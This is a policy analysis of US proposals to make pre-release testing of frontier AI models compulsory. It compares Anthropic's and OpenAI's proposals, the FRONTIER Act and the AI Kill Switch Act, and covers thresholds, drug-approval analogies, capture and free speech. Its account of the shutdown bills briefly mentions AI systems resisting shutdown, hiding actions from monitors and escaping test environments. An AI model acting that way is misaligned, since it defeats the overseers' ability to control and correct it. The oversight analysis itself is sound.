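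People who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to see things as the company does. SE Gyges, a hostile critic, argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Accenture has a plainer conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and that Accenture is the largest business user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic agrees that pooled or government funding would be better but says that neither exists yet.

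METR's criticisms of the August report suggest that its ties haven't silenced it. But the reviewers wrote them before the team moved in, and the present arrangement is less than two months old. Other industries reduce the danger by rotating inspectors and restricting where they can work next. Some senior American bank examiners, for example, must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With rotation, though, each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems. Charnock et al. suggest that an evaluator's off-site colleagues could regularly review the findings instead.

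A company can still end a voluntary arrangement when it dislikes the results. Government inspectors with legal powers would be harder to send away, and the United States already keeps at least two at every nuclear power plant. Placing a six-person team, the size of METR's, at each of the six companies that signed the September accord would take 36 people, slightly more than the 34 new posts NIST has requested for CAISI.

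## Should testing before release be compulsory?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei asked Congress to make testing of frontier models compulsory, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies" to solve the whole problem. He argued that a single careless company could endanger the public even if the others were careful (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits among themselves. Two bills introduced in the House in July take different approaches. The proposals differ most over who may stop a model, and few would require an outsider to test every model before release.

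### The proposals

In June, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed that large developers test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. Developers would publish the results and regularly hire an independent evaluator, who would see unredacted reports and the most capable models and then publish a review. A government agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator lacked time, access or independence, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer, bar its next models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options, one of which would require the agency to ask a court for each remedy.

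Amodei's November outline is stricter. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would have to test frontier models, and the government could block internal training as well as releases. Companies would also assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. They would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. But Amodei (2026) calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

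Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted this. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The leading developers can evidently tolerate delays of some weeks, but each chose when to pause and could resume whenever it liked.

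The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would make the largest developers hire assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessors would report at least every six months and would also cover internal use. Developers would not need a permit to release a model, but the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

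Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would not require testing before release. Companies would have to be able to shut their systems down, and the homeland security secretary could order them to do so after certain incidents. These include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally killing ten people or causing $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing don't count, so the bill might not have covered the summer's break-ins. The FRONTIER Act has no such general exception. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that bill, it would require a report within 72 hours whenever a model escapes its test environment, even if nobody is hurt.

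OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies. Each would promise not to pass a common limit on capability until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The Rupture Brief points out that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Who may block | For how long | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
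| **Anthropic's framework** | Over 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency, perhaps only through a court | Until the developer corrects the violation | Fast court review, as an option |
| **Amodei's outline** | Frontier models | Government or licensed organisations | The government | Not fixed | A "well-defined administrative process" |
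| **FRONTIER Act** | Over 10²⁶ operations; licensed assessors only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer; assessors review its work | The commerce secretary | Up to 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | A hearing, then a federal court once the order is final |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | Systems needing over $100 million of computing, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them | Nobody before release | The homeland security secretary, after an incident | No limit | A petition within 48 hours; a federal appeals court within 60 days |
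| **OpenAI's proposal** | Models that reach an agreed limit | Each developer | Each developer | Until its monitoring reaches a milestone | None |

A bill from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal is closer to what most people would mean by compulsory testing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill would force the most powerful developers to submit models to an Energy Department programme before putting them on the market. Fines would start at $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer must publish its own assessments by the day of release, but the model could go on sale months before the licensed assessor's next report.

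### Deciding which models a law covers

A compulsory scheme needs to define what it covers in a way that developers can't dispute or quietly avoid. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, foreign and voluntary rules, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope look small but have often held up legislation.

Most laws and bills set their thresholds by training computation. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so officials can get early notice, and the amount is fairly hard to hide. But better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Suppose a dangerous model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and the requirement halves every year. By 2028 it would need 5 × 10²⁵ and fall below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The bill makes this worse by letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it. Anthropic's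 framework would have an agency review the criteria every year and perhaps replace computation with a capability threshold.

The Kill Switch Act uses the cost of the computing instead. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rental price halves, the same money buys twice as many, and the law no longer covers models of the earlier size unless officials update the definition, which the bill requires them to do annually.

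Revenue and spending thresholds are easy to audit and spare small companies, but they are poor measures of how dangerous a model is. The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to use a licensed assessor only if both its revenue and its spending are high, so a company could spend $20 billion on an extremely capable model and avoid assessment because it had sold very little. Anthropic's test, which requires only one of the two, closes that gap. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds free them from the burden.

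A capability benchmark, such as the NSA's classified hacking test, measures the abilities that worry officials. But using one to decide which models must be tested is circular, because someone has to test a model to get its score.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours perplexity. Before the later stages of training, a model assigns a probability p to each possible next word fragment. Its loss is the average of −ln p for the fragments that actually come next, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. OpenAI measures this on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these are perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, so a model at the lower loss was about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments.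 A commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that perplexity has the advantage over computation of capturing gains in efficiency.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index. He also thinks developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies currently measure loss on their own private code, so their numbers aren't comparable.

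Evidence from open-weight models supports the objection about missing capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open models, with a 95% range of 35 to 75%. If that holds for closed models, which Ivanov considers uncertain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

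Testing every model on the same secret text, held by a neutral body, would make perplexity scores comparable, but they would not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning whatever text was used. Perplexity is therefore more useful for warning officials that a strong model is coming than for deciding whether that model is safe. The most practical law would probably use computation or spending, which are both known early, to decide which models must be tested, and test results to decide how much further scrutiny each model gets.

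### The comparison with drug approval

Kevin Hassett spoke in May of proving models safe "just like an FDA drug." In June, Amodei also compared AI to pharmaceuticals, as well as to cars and aviation, Quartz (2026) reported.

Some of the drug approval system carries over well to AI. The manufacturer pays for the trials and knows the product best, while the FDA sets standards for the evidence and checks it. Trials begin with a few people and expand as the results allow, much as a limited release of an AI model precedes a general one. Doctors keep reporting side effects after approval, and the agency can act on those reports. Companies also can't opt out of the process.

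The comparison with drug approval fails because nobody can list all of a frontier model's uses beforehand. The FDA approves a drug for a stated use at a stated dose, so it can weigh, say, fewer heart attacks against more stomach bleeding. A frontier model writes software, tutors children and answers medical questions. The FRONTIER Act nevertheless calls for assessors to judge whether safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it doesn't explain how to total the benefits of a general-purpose model.

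A drug stays chemically the same after approval, even when doctors prescribe it for unapproved uses, whereas a released AI model keeps changing and users keep finding new abilities in it. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman, argues that developers can't predict or explain every outcome, and that required evaluations are a good first step but shouldn't make anyone complacent (Office of Rep. Liccardo).

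Compulsory testing could also delay a model's release while other models improve. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. If reviewing a model took ten months, that length would more than quadruple in the meantime (2^(10/4.7) ≈ 4.4), and open models would probably have caught up with the one still awaiting approval.

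The rule for starting drug trials fits AI better than the rule for approving drugs. A company that wants to start testing a new drug on people sends the FDA its plans and can begin after 30 days unless the agency orders a hold. A similar rule for AI would give officials a fixed period to find a reason to object, without requiring anyone to prove that a general-purpose model is safe for every use.

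### Delay and competition

Opponents of compulsory testing worry that it will slow American companies while others carry on. Delay would do some harm, including to defenders, who would wait longer for better security tools. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, holding a closed model back for 30 days shortens its public lead by between a seventh and a quarter. But the developer can keep improving its models during that time, and competitors that train their own models on its answers have to wait for its release too.

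A rule that binds every American developer also removes one disadvantage of waiting, since a careful company no longer loses customers to a domestic rival that skipped the test. It could still lose them to foreign rivals. To address this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with strong controls on chip exports to China, limits on Chinese access to data centres, and better protection for weights. Those measures might preserve an American lead, but they are hard to get right, and the case for testing is weaker if it depends on all of them working. A short deadline for testing is a more dependable protection against delay.

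### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when an industry, or its largest firms, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic can pay for lawyers, evaluators and secure testing rooms far more easily than a start-up can, so heavy requirements could protect it from competition. In September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company's advocacy draws this accusation.

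The published thresholds are some evidence against the charge that Anthropic aims to burden small rivals. Only a handful of companies could fall into the FRONTIER Act's highest tier, and they would bear most of the cost. The framework exempts developers below $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending.

A more convincing version of the charge is that a company might accept modest federal duties in exchange for Congress overriding stricter state ones. In its June framework, Anthropic opposes this unless the federal rules are at least as strong as its own strongest proposals. But a draft variation on the FRONTIER Act that later leaked from the company would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing. OpenAI is open to a similar criticism. The Institute for Security and Technology's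 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's June proposal covered the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the methods and institutions needed to measure risk.

Sacks's charge is therefore a good reason to check each bill's clause on state law and who chooses the assessors. It doesn't show that compulsory testing is a bad idea, just as drug companies' influence on the FDA doesn't show that drugs should go untested.

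### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution makes it very hard for the government to block publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers print secret documents about the Vietnam War because the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying a ban. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a film censorship board, the court held that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt ruling from a judge.

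Courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Two years later another appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but let the government restrict what the program did. A developer that publishes open weights has a better claim to be a publisher than one that sells access to its model. Officials can more easily defend restricting a model because it can break into networks than because of what it tells people.

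The FRONTIER Act would satisfy part of the *Freedman* test, since the government must show at the hearing that adequate evidence supports its order. But a developer can't bring an ordinary court challenge until the order becomes final, which may take 45 days. Before that, it may only argue that the Act itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If judges decide that releasing a model is speech, this delay looks like the most vulnerable part of the bill. A duty to let evaluators test a model raises a much smaller problem, because it doesn't by itself stop a release.

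### Political misuse

The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the commerce secretary, who signed June's letter to Anthropic. People who feared the June restrictions were a way to punish a disfavoured company may not want the same official to have a broader power that also covers internal research.

But the government has already shown that it can take a model off the market without such a law. LawAI, a legal research group, argues that Congress should legislate soon because the June controls had an improvised legal basis and gave the company no due process. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to give notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent, and to send Congress the order and its basis within three days. The June export-control letter, which set a 90-minute deadline and gave no written details, would not have met those requirements.

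The bill would also become the government's only means of restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would block some uses of export controls, but an administration could get around it by citing a different ground, such as foreign policy. The protection isn't especially quick either, since a hearing decision could take 30 days from the developer's application, whereas the June controls ended within 18 days. Even if the bill had been in force then, Anthropic would probably have settled the matter by negotiating.

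Its own framework adds a requirement to hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards, a useful safeguard that the bill lacks. If that requirement had applied in June, officials would have had to explain why Fable was off the market when, by Anthropic's account, weaker models could do the same thing.

### Between a voluntary scheme and a licence

Congress could make testing compulsory without making developers get permission to release their models. Every covered developer would hand over its model by a set date before release and could launch on schedule unless officials issued a written order. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model due out on 30 April, had to give it to testers by 31 March. If the testers found a serious danger on 20 April, the secretary could stop the launch and would have to defend that decision. If they ran out of time, the launch would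 go ahead. This rule would settle what happens when the 30 days expire, which the voluntary framework leaves unclear, and would prevent officials from blocking a model by not responding. But an understaffed agency would sometimes let a dangerous model through, so officials would still need powers to act after release.

Licensed assessors could take on some of the work, but the FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose and pay its own, and assessors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill revokes an assessor's licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem. But it also gives assessors almost complete immunity from lawsuits, which weakens their incentive to be strict. Anthropic suggests pooling the funding and assigning highly rated evaluators at random, which would address the conflict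 of interest more directly, although there are very few qualified people to assign.

Time limits make a power to block easier to accept. The Kill Switch Act sets none, so a shutdown order could last until the department or a court reversed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order lapses unless the secretary makes a new finding, based on current facts, every 90 days. When a company can't sell its product, the government should bear the burden of justifying the order, as it does under this rule. A judge should be able to review even the first order within days, and to hear evidence about weapons or intelligence in private if necessary.

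### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers and take control in January. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, who leads the Senate Democrats, said they would make AI a top priority, Stanton reported. Any bill that hasn't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. The Kill Switch Act was also introduced on 23 July.

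President Trump can veto whatever the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto any AI regulation and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, saying Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing. Amodei's plan has few obvious conservative supporters. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in National Review, reported that his proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic.

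The FRONTIER Act starts in the best position, because it already has supporters in both parties and doesn't create the licensing requirement that Trump's June order disclaims. State law may be the hardest part to negotiate. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years and made federal testing voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act would indefinitely bar states from imposing new risk disclosure, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. Democrats from California and New York, whose states have the strongest laws to lose, will have more say over that clause in January than they had in July.
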